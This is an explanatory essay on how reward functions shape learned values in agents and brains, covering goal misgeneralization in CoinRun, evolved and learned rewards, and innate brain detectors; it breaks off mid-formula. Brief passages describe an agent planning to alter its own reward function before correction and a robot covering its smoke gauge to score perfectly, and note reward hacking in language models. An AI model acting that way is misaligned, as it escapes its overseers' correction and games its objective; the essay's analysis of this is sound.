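*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows why values for several goals reveal more about where a move leads than values for one goal. In a maze with one goal, a square's value depends only on its distance from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, two squares three steps away both have a value of 0.9³ = 0.729, so the values don't show which of them a move leads to. Values for a second goal usually distinguish the two squares, because squares equally far from the first goal are rarely equally far from the second.

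Letcher and colleagues searched for the world model that best fitted an agent's learned values, the reverse of the usual calculation of values from a model. In a small world of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the rules of movement almost perfectly. They needed 4 goals when wind disturbed the moves and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also recovered a model from a robot-arm agent that had trained on only four target positions. New agents trained entirely inside that model learned to reach chosen speeds almost optimally, although the original agent's rewards had not depended on speed. Speed was recoverable because it affects where the arm will be next, but the model would still omit a curtain that affects none of the rewards.

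Brains represent the same input differently depending on the current goal. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes an experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of the same dots, and activity in their prefrontal cortex differed with the task. In another experiment, people imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire, and their brain activity reflected how useful each object was for that purpose. A robot trained on a single penalty has no comparable way to treat the curtains as relevant when somebody asks it to close them.

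### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained on an accurate reward can still learn to treat the wrong feature as important. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

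In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues something that merely accompanied reward in training. In one example, going right and getting the coin earned identical rewards in every training level, and the agent learned to go right, apparently because that was easier to learn.

An agent can still run into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

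Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates the value function. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic gave much higher values to those near the end, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The actor, which chooses the actions, had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

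Another of their games shows how temporal-difference learning can contribute to an agent valuing objects that earn no reward themselves. The agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so value spread back from the chests to the keys. When keys were plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests.

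Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. But the researchers knew to vary the coin's position because they already knew that the coin was the goal.

In the living room example, suppose every fire in the robot's training began with a faulty socket that also made the radio hiss. The hiss then predicts damage as accurately as smoke does, and it changes the whole microphone signal, while smoke changes only one gauge reading.

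| Change | Before any fire | After varied fires | If the radio hissed before every fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain moves | 0 | Near zero | Near zero |
| Radio hisses | 0 | Near zero | Possibly highest |
| Battery falls from 20 to 19 | 0 | Slight | Slight |
| Smoke reading rises from 2 to 3 | 0 | Highest at night | Possibly near zero |
| Lamp comes on at the robot's press | 0 | Near zero | Near zero |

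When the fires vary, the robot's ranking matches the householder's. In the last column, the robot might fail to respond to a kitchen fire while the radio plays normally, even though its training record would show no mistakes.

### The drug a person refuses

A learned value function can also override the reward it came from. In *Reward Function Design*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug. The brain's reward function would score taking it as very good, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Their value function scores the plan as bad, and that score determines what they do. Some people also change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids.

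This can happen because the agent judges a plan by its learned values and receives the reward only after it has acted. If the person took the drug, the rush would start to raise the drug's learned value, but a person who refuses never receives that correction. Byrnes calls this goal misgeneralization too, even though most people would call the refusal wise. It is a warning for programmers because an artificial agent could likewise plan to alter its own reward function, and a correction after it had done so would come too late.

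Byrnes distinguishes this from a fault in the reward function. If the household robot's penalty depended on the smoke gauge, covering the gauge would earn a perfect score. The value function could then estimate future reward accurately and still assign the highest value to the wrong action. This problem also arises in language models trained for high scores.

### Reward as evidence

The drug example leaves open whether a person's values are the rewards, the learned estimates or something else. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that identifying value with either expected value or intrinsic reward is incomplete. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, the alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell propose that people have beliefs about their own values and use reward as evidence to revise those beliefs.

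Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.1 probability that they value an unfamiliar dish. They would enjoy the first bite with probability 0.9 if they value the dish and 0.2 if they don't, so enjoying it raises the 0.1 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third. A drug rush is almost certain whatever they value, so they learn almost nothing about their values from it. Wentworth and Lorell compare it to a television whose left half turns blue, which a viewer blames on a faulty set because televisions often fail that way. In temporal-difference learning, by contrast, a rush worth 50 points of reward raises the estimated value.

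Wentworth and Lorell define a person's actual values as the consistent valuation that best compresses the person's reward signals. They think values are real in the same sense as Harry Potter. He doesn't exist, but anyone who wants to predict or compress the books needs the concept of him. They acknowledge that whether a person's rewards compress well in this way is an empirical question.

One commenter on the essay objected that some people say they love a drug and plan to take more of it. They receive the same rush as the person who dismisses it, so we can't tell from the rush alone whether it is a faulty signal. The commenter thinks these people differ in whether the idea of themselves taking the drug feels good or bad. Wentworth and Lorell's account can accommodate this by treating that feeling as another reward to explain. A commenter on *reward is the evidence from which we learn about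 our values* imagines a sadist who feels good when hurting people but doesn't endorse it and refrains. Intuitively, this person values not hurting people, despite the pleasure it would bring.

Another commenter raised the case of rats that dislike salt until their bodies lack it. Salt then becomes rewarding, but it seems more natural to say that the rats valued a balanced body all along. A reply applies the compression test, by which the rats' values never changed if one lasting value explains their rewards before and after the reversal more compactly than two successive values do.

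The compression test helps less with the sadist. If pleasure in cruelty is frequent and regular, the most compact description of the rewards may include it. Dismissing that pleasure requires a prior belief about which rewards are trustworthy, much as the television viewer needs to know how televisions fail. An artificial agent would need such beliefs too. A household robot that treated penalties as evidence could recognize and ignore a penalty caused by a broken smoke gauge, but with the wrong beliefs about faults it could also dismiss a penalty from its owner.

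## Reward functions found by evolutionary or automated search

A robot that learns from a penalty for fire damage may lose its house before it learns that smoke signals fire. Its designer could instead give thousands of simulated robots different reward functions, simulate each robot's whole lifetime, and install in the real robot the reward function whose robots saved the most houses. Without anyone having told it that smoke was bad, the real robot would then have a reason to avoid smoke from its first day.

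### Two nested searches

In this kind of search, an outer process picks a reward function, and an inner learner spends a whole lifetime learning from it. The outer process then scores that lifetime and tries other reward functions. The learner never receives this score, which researchers call fitness, after the biological term for reproductive success.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set this out as the optimal reward framework. An agent with reward function r lives in an environment drawn from some range of environments. Its life produces a history h, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The optimal reward function is

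r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

The average covers the different environments and the chance events within each life. The candidates include the obvious choice, a fitness-based reward that the agent receives whenever its fitness rises, so the best candidate can't do worse than that.

The outer search can only build into the reward function what holds across lifetimes. If smoke precedes fire in every simulated house, the reward function can include a penalty for smoke. But the kitchen is in a different place in each house, so each robot has to learn its location, and that knowledge goes into the robot's value function.

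Nolfi and Floreano's *Learning and Evolution* explains why evolution and learning need each other. Evolution receives a single number per lifetime, such as the number of offspring. An individual's senses deliver far more information, but that information indicates only very indirectly how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of this information into a reward signal. Batali and Grundy's *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996) argues that learning could not do this alone. An animal that learned its standard of evaluation would need another standard to guide that learning, so at least one must be innate.

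### Ackley and Littman's inherited goals

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early version of this arrangement in 1991. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to hide in and walls. Each creature had two small neural networks. The action network chose its movements and kept learning throughout its life. The evaluation network turned its sensory input into one number, a judgement of how good the situation was. Creatures inherited the evaluation network, and it never changed during their lives. The reward at each step was the change in its output:

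r = (evaluation now) − (evaluation one step earlier)

A creature would learn to approach whatever its evaluation network scored highly when nearby, whether plants or carnivores. One that learned to approach carnivores would probably die without offspring. Ackley and Littman did not need to write a fitness formula, because selection happened through survival and reproduction.

In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out that the original paper gave no learning rates, code or statistical tests. They rebuilt the simulation and ran each type of population 4,000 times. Each run ended when every creature was dead or after 2,000 steps.

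| Type of creature | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random network | 905 |
| Random moves | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution with learning worked best, as in 1991, but evolution added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved alone. The average rose more, to 1,277 steps, when Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of graded if-then rules. Runs of 2,000 steps also give evolution little time, whereas the original study described effects that appeared over more than three million steps.

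An effect called shielding makes inherited goals hard to judge from behaviour, because a population can behave well while carrying bad goals. For example, a creature that flees carnivores from birth may rarely act on an evaluation network that rates carnivores highly, so selection does not remove the mistake.

Batali and Grundy raise a different doubt, that Ackley and Littman left little for evolution to discover. Ackley and Littman fed each creature's health and energy directly into its evaluation network, and those two quantities determined which creatures died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy instead used abstract worlds with 16 states and four actions, in which no input was labelled as health. In one world, a state was a row of four binary digits and each action flipped one of them. A state with two 1s raised fitness, a state with three or four lowered it, and the rest had no effect.

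Some populations evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning. These evaluations were also systematically wrong about the worlds, and the errors often made good behaviour more likely. An accurate measure of fitness is therefore not always the most useful reward.

### The hungry-thirsty agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed this with a much simpler agent. It lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions vary between lives but stay fixed within each life.

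Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent therefore has to keep crossing the grid for water.

The agent learns by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each situation. A life lasts 75,000 steps. A reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such functions. The best one was:

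| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is nearly always hungry, so the top row, with a thirst penalty of 0.04, matters most. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of this size. The search thus showed that water matters, even though the fitness measure doesn't include it.

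The size of the thirst penalty is critical because it determines how much a drink is worth relative to a meal. A drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average, which saves the agent about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. A meal usually raises its reward from −0.01 to 0.5, a gain of 0.51. By this rough calculation, a drink is worth slightly less than a meal. If the penalty were ten times larger, a drink would be worth about eight meals, and the agent would benefit from staying beside the water. Some of the 3,240 reward functions did produce agents that were rarely thirsty and ate too little.

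### Why fitness was not the best reward

Under a fitness-based reward, an agent that drinks gets no reward until it has crossed the grid and eaten. The value of that meal then has to spread back to the water one step at a time. The thirst penalty gives the agent feedback as soon as it drinks.

If the agent had unlimited time, a suitable learning algorithm and a full view of its situation, it would eventually do as well as possible with the fitness-based reward. The thirst penalty helps because the agent's lifetime is short and the time it spends learning counts towards its score.

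A second experiment shows the same thing with an agent whose world model is wrong. A bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can see only when it is on the same square. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so its model keeps predicting food where it found food before. Singh and colleagues searched for the best weighted sum of two rewards, one for eating and one for taking an action the bird had not taken recently in the same situation. The second reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that situation. An action last taken two steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken 100 steps ago earns 0.99.

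| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on variety | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird with the obvious reward typically ate one worm and then got stuck. The best reward weighted variety almost seven times as heavily as food, which kept the bird checking all three corridors. This curiosity keeps the bird from getting stuck even though its model is still faulty. A bird that remembered where it had already looked would need much less curiosity, so the best reward depends on the learner as well as the world.

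In a third experiment, food was hidden in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best reward function penalized hunger slightly less while a box was opening. Agents with this reward function spent those 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, much as young animals play, and had already learned to open boxes when the food appeared.

Barto and Şimşek's *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* describes an earlier agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a bell and a toy monkey. Its designers specified in advance that changes in light and sound were salient, and the agent earned rewards when it failed to predict them. An outer search could have tested whether those were the right changes to single out.

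Evolutionary search can also be used to shape what an agent remembers instead of its reward function. Ramicic and Bonarini (2019), in *Selective Perception As a Mechanism To Adapt Agents To The Environment*, evolved a filter that controls which experiences an agent stores in memory to learn from. They scored each filter by the total reward its agent collected. After 100 generations, the filters had become more selective and favoured experiences in which the situation had changed in an informative way.

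### Learning the reward by gradient

Testing every candidate works only for small reward functions. With 20 adjustable numbers and ten possible values for each, there would be 10²⁰ candidates. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) avoided testing them all by making the reward function a neural network and improving it gradually.

Let η stand for the weights of the reward network and θ for the weights of the agent's policy. Each cycle has three steps:

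1. The agent acts, and the reward network computes an intrinsic reward from everything that has happened in the agent's life so far.
2. The agent changes θ to earn more of that intrinsic reward.
3. The outer process calculates how a small change in η would have changed θ, and how the change in θ would have affected the lifetime score. It then adjusts η to raise the score.

The third step applies the chain rule from calculus. Tracing the effects through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so Zheng and colleagues traced them through only a few and trained another network to estimate the rest of the lifetime score. Each new agent started with a random policy and inherited only the reward function.

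In one of the small grid worlds used to test the reward network, the agent had 200 attempts per life to find a hidden goal that never moved. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back there. A count bonus and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept rewarding exploration even after the agent had found the goal.

Another world had three objects whose values were fixed for each life. A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. C is better on average, but A beats it in about 37 per cent of lives, so agents benefit from trying both once. The learned reward led agents to try both, return to the better one and avoid B throughout. In a version where A and C swapped values every 250 attempts, the learned reward for the object the agents currently preferred turned negative shortly before the swap, which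 made them readier to switch.

The learned rewards also helped when Zheng and colleagues changed the agent by reversing the directions of its controls, adding diagonal moves or using a different learning algorithm. A rival method, which passed on a trained policy instead of a reward, learned faster under the original controls but did poorly once they were reversed. Reversing the controls makes a habit of pressing left wrong, but a reward for reaching an object stays correct. The tests used the same small worlds, so they don't show that the rewards would suit new surroundings.

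### Rewards written by language models

A language model can propose reward functions as program code, so the outer search relies much less on random changes. Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, the system trained an agent with each, and GPT-4 revised the best one after receiving the training results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. The researchers still supplied the task and the score used to pick the best reward.

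Automated search can also find the rule by which an agent learns from reward. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included several of Zheng's co-authors reported that a rule found by searching across many agents and environments outperformed all existing rules on Atari games. The agents received their rewards from the games, so the search improved their learning but did not determine what counted as reward.

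### What the designer still decides

In all these systems except Ackley and Littman's, people wrote the outer score. People also chose the range of environments and the features that a reward function could use. The hungry-thirsty search could find that water matters because its candidate reward functions could refer to thirst, but a search would never find that smoke matters if its candidates could not refer to smoke.

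Suppose the household robot's candidate reward functions can refer to all five changes. The outer process scores each simulated life in one of three ways.

| Change | Scored on fire damage, with varied fires | Scored on the robot's working hours, with varied fires | Scored on fire damage, with no fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain moves | Near zero | Near zero | Arbitrary |
| Radio hisses | Near zero | Near zero | Arbitrary |
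| Battery falls from 20 to 19 | Second: a dead robot raises no alarm | Highest | Arbitrary |
| Smoke reading rises from 2 to 3 | Highest at night | Second: a fire would destroy the robot | Arbitrary |
| Lamp comes on at the robot's press | Near zero | Near zero | Arbitrary |

In the last column, every reward function gets the same score, so the search has no basis for choosing one. Rare fires cause a milder form of this problem. If one house in 500 burns each year, the search needs about 50,000 simulated years to include 100 fires. The designer could make fires more common in the simulation, but if half the houses burn, the search might select a robot that responds to smoke from a toaster as if the house were on fire.

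The selected reward is also only a stand-in for the outer score. If thirst stopped interfering with eating, the hungry-thirsty agent would still be penalized for being thirsty and would waste time walking to the water. Similarly, if the robot could lower the smoke reading in every simulated house only by putting out the fire, the search might select a reward for low readings. In a real house, opening a window also lowers the reading, but the fresh air feeds the fire. Unlike in goal misgeneralization, the reward itself is wrong for the real house, so further learning would make the robot better at opening windows.

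Continuing the outer search after conditions change could correct a reward that no longer suits them. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulated ecosystem in which rewards kept changing along with the surroundings, and agents gave up a behaviour that their rewards had initially favoured. But an outer search uses results from both failed and successful agents, and outside a simulation those failures would cause real harm, such as house fires.

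## Innate detectors in the brain

Evolution has shaped reward functions in animals for hundreds of millions of years. One result is that a mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead without first learning about birds of prey. The response comes from an innate detector, a circuit fixed before learning that responds to one kind of input. These detectors are crude, but animals that start life with them come to care about things no simple circuit could recognize, such as a hidden predator or a friend's opinion.

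### Learning and Steering Subsystems

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts, based on whether they learn from scratch. What he calls the Learning Subsystem does, so its outputs are random and useless early in life and gradually become useful with experience. It makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It contains rules that the genome specifies, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or treating certain patterns of input as a sign that the animal is leaning over a precipice.

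The Steering Subsystem can act without the Learning Subsystem, which is useful when a single mistake would be fatal. It also sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, although their cortexes run similar learning algorithms.

The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. Byrnes therefore rejects the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which evolution stacked a mammalian brain on top of a reptilian one, though the division resembles it. The proportions have changed since then. The telencephalon, which contains most of the learning parts, takes up 22 per cent of brain volume in frogs, 51 per cent in chickens and 87 per cent in humans.

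### Why the brain processes vision twice

The visual cortex belongs to the Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem has its own visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem. The neuroscientist David Linden cites this duplication as an example of clumsy evolutionary design, but Byrnes argues that an engineer should copy it.

The genome can't connect the visual cortex to an escape response in advance, because there is no way to know beforehand which cortical neurons, if any, will learn to represent an expanding dark shape. It can connect a circuit in the superior colliculus, which is in the same place in every mouse. The cortex is still necessary because many useful patterns, such as the smell of one particular tree, are too specific for evolution to have built a detector.

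Other senses are arranged the same way. Taste signals reach both the cortex and a nucleus in the brainstem. In fruit flies, smell signals reach both the mushroom body, which learns, and the lateral horn, which Byrnes classifies as innate.

An innate detector can work without a concept of what it detects. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes describes the human face detector as responding to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, a pattern that faces happen to match. The mouse's detector responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of its view.

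An animal can use the expansion of an approaching object's image to estimate when it will arrive, even without knowing what it is. A distant object of width w at distance d covers an angle of about w/d. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about wv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the unknown width and gives d/v, the time until impact. A shape that covers 4 degrees and is growing by 2 degrees per second will arrive in about two seconds, whether it is a small bird nearby or a large one further off. The same calculation would make the household robot back away when the curtain blows towards its camera.

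### Newborns, chicks and songbirds

The evidence for a built-in human face detector comes mainly from newborns, who turn further to follow a moving face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Byrnes cites a 1991 paper by Morton and Johnson for the view that the brainstem forces attention onto faces, and suspects the brainstem does something similar for speech sounds.

A crude detector can train a much better one. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that can learn to recognize hands and gaze direction without anyone labeling either. The model starts with only a detector for events in which one object sets another moving, and it labels the likely cause of the movement as a hand. Once it can recognize hands, and if an innate face detector draws its attention to the eyes, it can learn where people are looking by assuming that they tend to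 look at hands.

Chicks show how this process can go wrong. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, argues that a chick's innate circuit detects something like a large moving object that stays nearby. That object is normally a parent, and the chick soon learns to recognize its own parents well enough to follow only them. Before then, during a critical period, it can imprint on a human or even a glider. Cannell made this argument in a comment on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, an essay by the alignment researcher Alexander Turner.

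Behaviour present at hatching need not come from a ready-made circuit. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz attributed chicks' pecking to an innate tendency. In the 1950s Lehrman objected, citing research by Kuo that traced pecking to movements the chick had made inside the egg. Lehrman argued that calling the behaviour innate does nothing to explain how it develops.

Even some fears that look innate may be partly learned. A commenter on Turner's essay reports that evolutionary psychologists once proposed a built-in fear of snakes and spiders, but that newer research favours a built-in tendency to look at such shapes. On this account, evolution made the shapes salient, and the extra attention people give them makes people more likely to learn to fear them from experience.

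The same commenter cites a comparison of 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari were unaffected. If surroundings shape even how people perceive length, a response common within one society is weak evidence that the genome specifies that response.

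Songbirds have an innate drive with a learned target. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons, some of which signal something close to the temporal-difference error, respond according to whether a note came closer to the memorized song or further from it. The genome can't contain a particular older bird's song, so the reward must depend on something the young bird has learned. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal.

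Brain anatomy gives indirect support to Byrnes's division. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits with those regions containing many purpose-built circuits, although counting cell types doesn't reveal what the circuits do. The fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, so even a small brain seems to use many separate training signals.

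### A spider out of sight

A spider detector in the superior colliculus can fire only when a spider is in view. A person who knows that a spider has crawled under the bed is in nearly the same danger, but no innate circuit can detect that knowledge. *Reward Function Design* uses this case to show why the response to spiders must generalize before the reward is computed, not only afterwards.

Suppose the detector produces a reward of −10 whenever a spider is visible. The person's value function initially assigns a hidden spider almost as low a value, say −8, because the two situations involve many of the same concepts. But a hidden spider produces no negative reward, so its value moves toward zero with experience. If each experience halves the value, it goes from −8 to −4, −2 and −1, and the person learns to feel better by closing their eyes.

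Temporal-difference learning would preserve some of the fear, because hidden spiders sometimes reappear. If one in ten does, and seeing a spider has a value of −10, a hidden spider has a value of about 0.1 × (−10) = −1. But that value reflects only the chance of seeing the spider again, and a spider can bite without being seen.

Byrnes's solution is a learned predictor placed before the reward signal. He sketches the mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), and it works roughly as follows:

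1. The superior colliculus detects a spider-like shape, and the brainstem triggers a fear reaction.
2. The brainstem also draws attention to the spider, so that concepts connected with spiders become active in the cortex.
3. A predictor receives those concepts as input and learns to forecast the brainstem's reaction.
4. Later, the person believes that a spider is nearby. Many of the same concepts are active, so the predictor forecasts fear, and the Steering Subsystem responds with a real negative reward.

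A value function learns from rewards, whereas this predictor helps to produce them. The hidden spider therefore still brings punishment, and ordinary learning still treats it as bad. This also explains how thinking alone can produce a reward, as in Byrnes's example of someone who realizes, an hour after a confusing remark, that it was a compliment.

Byrnes calls such predictors Thought Assessors. According to the Asterisk essay, each may begin with many inputs from the Learning Subsystem and keep those that help it predict a particular innate reaction. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, predicting reactions such as crying, goosebumps or running from a predator.

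Laughter is one of the better-developed examples. Byrnes proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, and researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo. As its predictor learns from more situations, the child starts to laugh at jokes, where the danger may be only a moment of social awkwardness.

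The predictor must not learn all the time. The detector doesn't fire while the spider is under the bed, so a predictor that was still learning would come to predict no reaction to hidden spiders. Byrnes therefore includes signals from the brainstem that change the learning rate. A critic in a discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objects that this control isn't selective, so if a spider appears in a dark corner, everything the cortex is representing at that moment should become frightening, including the corner.

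To see how serious this objection is, suppose a person meets spiders in three places. The predictor's forecast is the sum of the weights of the things present. All weights start at zero, and the correct forecast is 1. After each meeting, the weights of the spider and that place each rise by 0.4 times the error.

| Meeting | Error | Spider's weight | Place's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corner | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
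| Bath | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Garage | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Varied experience attaches most of the fear to the spider. But if the predictor learns only when the detector fires, the corner keeps its weight of 0.40 however often the person finds it empty. If the predictor also learns at other times, the person loses the fear of the corner, but also of the hidden spider, whose weight falls from 0.78 to 0.47 after one quiet moment. Drawing attention to the spider should help by weakening the corner's signal. It seems unlikely to remove the problem entirely, and people do become afraid of places where something frightening happened.

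### Can the genome find a learned concept?

Turner's essay starts with a designer who wants an AI agent to value trees. The designer can't write code in advance that counts the trees in the agent's world model, because nobody knows how the trained network will represent them. Turner argues that the genome has the same limitation. It can connect a detector of cute faces to the retina, whose wiring is predictable, but it can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, family or being cheated.

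Concepts might still form in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, so the genome could specify a circuit that checks that place. Turner answers that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would fail in them. If such a circuit were an important reason why people care about others, people blind from birth should lack that concern. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some way to detect such thoughts at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 per cent after talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of Lehrman's argument about pecking.

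Cannell replied that evolution must have solved this problem repeatedly, since every learning brain had to work with older innate circuits. In his solution, which he calls proxy matching, a simple innate circuit responds at roughly the same times as a learned one, and the brain uses this correlation to connect them. He extends the idea from imprinting to sexual attraction, which could start from crude detectors for body shape and symmetry. Turner objected that imprinting relies on things the animal can sense directly, and asked what simple signal could reliably indicate being cheated.

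Jan Kulveit, another commenter, argues that the signals come from inside the body. Control systems for hunger, danger and mating evolved before the cortex, and the cortex learned partly by predicting their states. Thinking about an armed stranger then activates the old fear chemistry without the genome having to locate the concept of a weapon. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed these older systems more, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

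Turner's argument against direct wiring is convincing, but a Thought Assessor avoids the problem by learning which neurons are useful. The genome only has to specify a reaction, something that triggers it early in life, and a rule for learning to predict the reaction. This explanation works well for spiders and plausibly for laughter. It is much less clear for the feeling of being cheated, because nobody in the exchange identified a trigger that Turner found convincing.

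### How much has to be built in?

Cannell thinks the brain needs few specific drives. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that empowerment, an agent's control over its own future, explains most human motivation. Power, knowledge, status and even fun are ways of gaining or using control, and curiosity follows because an agent has to understand the world to control it. His main exceptions are sexual attraction and the empathy and altruism that bind people to family and allies.

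Byrnes objects that curiosity alone has no direction. A curious agent could spend its life studying the shapes of clouds. It could even ignore the outside world and mentally run Rule 110, a simple procedure for updating a row of zeros and ones that produces endlessly complex patterns. The household robot that studied rolling pebbles while a cable smouldered had the same problem. Byrnes therefore expects a general intelligence to also need a drive to pay attention to things such as people, language and technology. He thinks both drives may be necessary only early in training, because an experienced agent will seek information whenever it helps with something else.

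Cannell replies that infants hear people talking for much of the day, and that machine-learning systems learn to model speech from recordings without a built-in speech detector. An innate detector might speed up learning slightly, but it can't be essential. This is a good argument that a general learner can learn speech if it hears enough speech. It doesn't show that a curious infant would choose to listen to speech over other complicated sounds, because the machines learned from recordings that people had chosen for them.

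Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether an infant can seek empowerment. Byrnes says that a baby can't calculate which actions will give it more control years later, so evolution supplied simpler substitutes, such as a fear of heights. He adds that vengeful people may gain power because others avoid provoking them, but they seek revenge because they are angry, not because they have calculated this benefit. Cannell answers that babies learn to control their own limbs through a general drive for control, and that the same drive later leads them to influence what their parents think, because the learning signal doesn't distinguish between an arm's position and a parent's mood.

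Another dispute is over why people like certain landscapes. In surveys, people from many countries preferred pictures with water, trees and open ground, which some psychologists explain by the habitats in which humans evolved. Cannell thinks the information in such scenes is enough to explain their appeal. Byrnes expects innate preferences because an animal in the wrong habitat may die before it can learn to avoid it. He proposes that the preference depends on some simple function of the image that tends to be high in good habitats, since the superior colliculus is too small and too low in resolution to support an innate detector of trees. Neither theory makes precise predictions. Byrnes can't specify the function, and the two men couldn't agree whether a river someone has seen from the same window for three years still provides information.

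Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than these examples suggest. Byrnes estimated that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code, and Cannell called this reasonable. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* gives the same estimate and contrasts it with the millions or billions of lines needed to describe everything an adult likes and wants. By this estimate, learning produces nearly all the detail in human values, but the built-in part is still far longer than the formula for empowerment.

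### Twenty objectives and nine flies

Researchers can test some of these ideas by comparing artificial agents with real animals. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) used recordings from nine fruit flies walking on a floating ball in the dark. Activity in one region of a fly's brain predicts whether it will turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later. The researchers trained agents in a simulated fly body with 20 different intrinsic rewards, covering curiosity, varied experience and control. Every tenth of a second, each agent chose among seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. After 50 million choices, the researchers stopped training and put the agents on a virtual ball, without light or smells, for nine runs of 30 minutes.

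Nine of the 20 methods produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction in at least part of the test. The best match was a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". It gives an agent a skill label z and the reward

r = log q(z|φ) − log π(a|φ,z)

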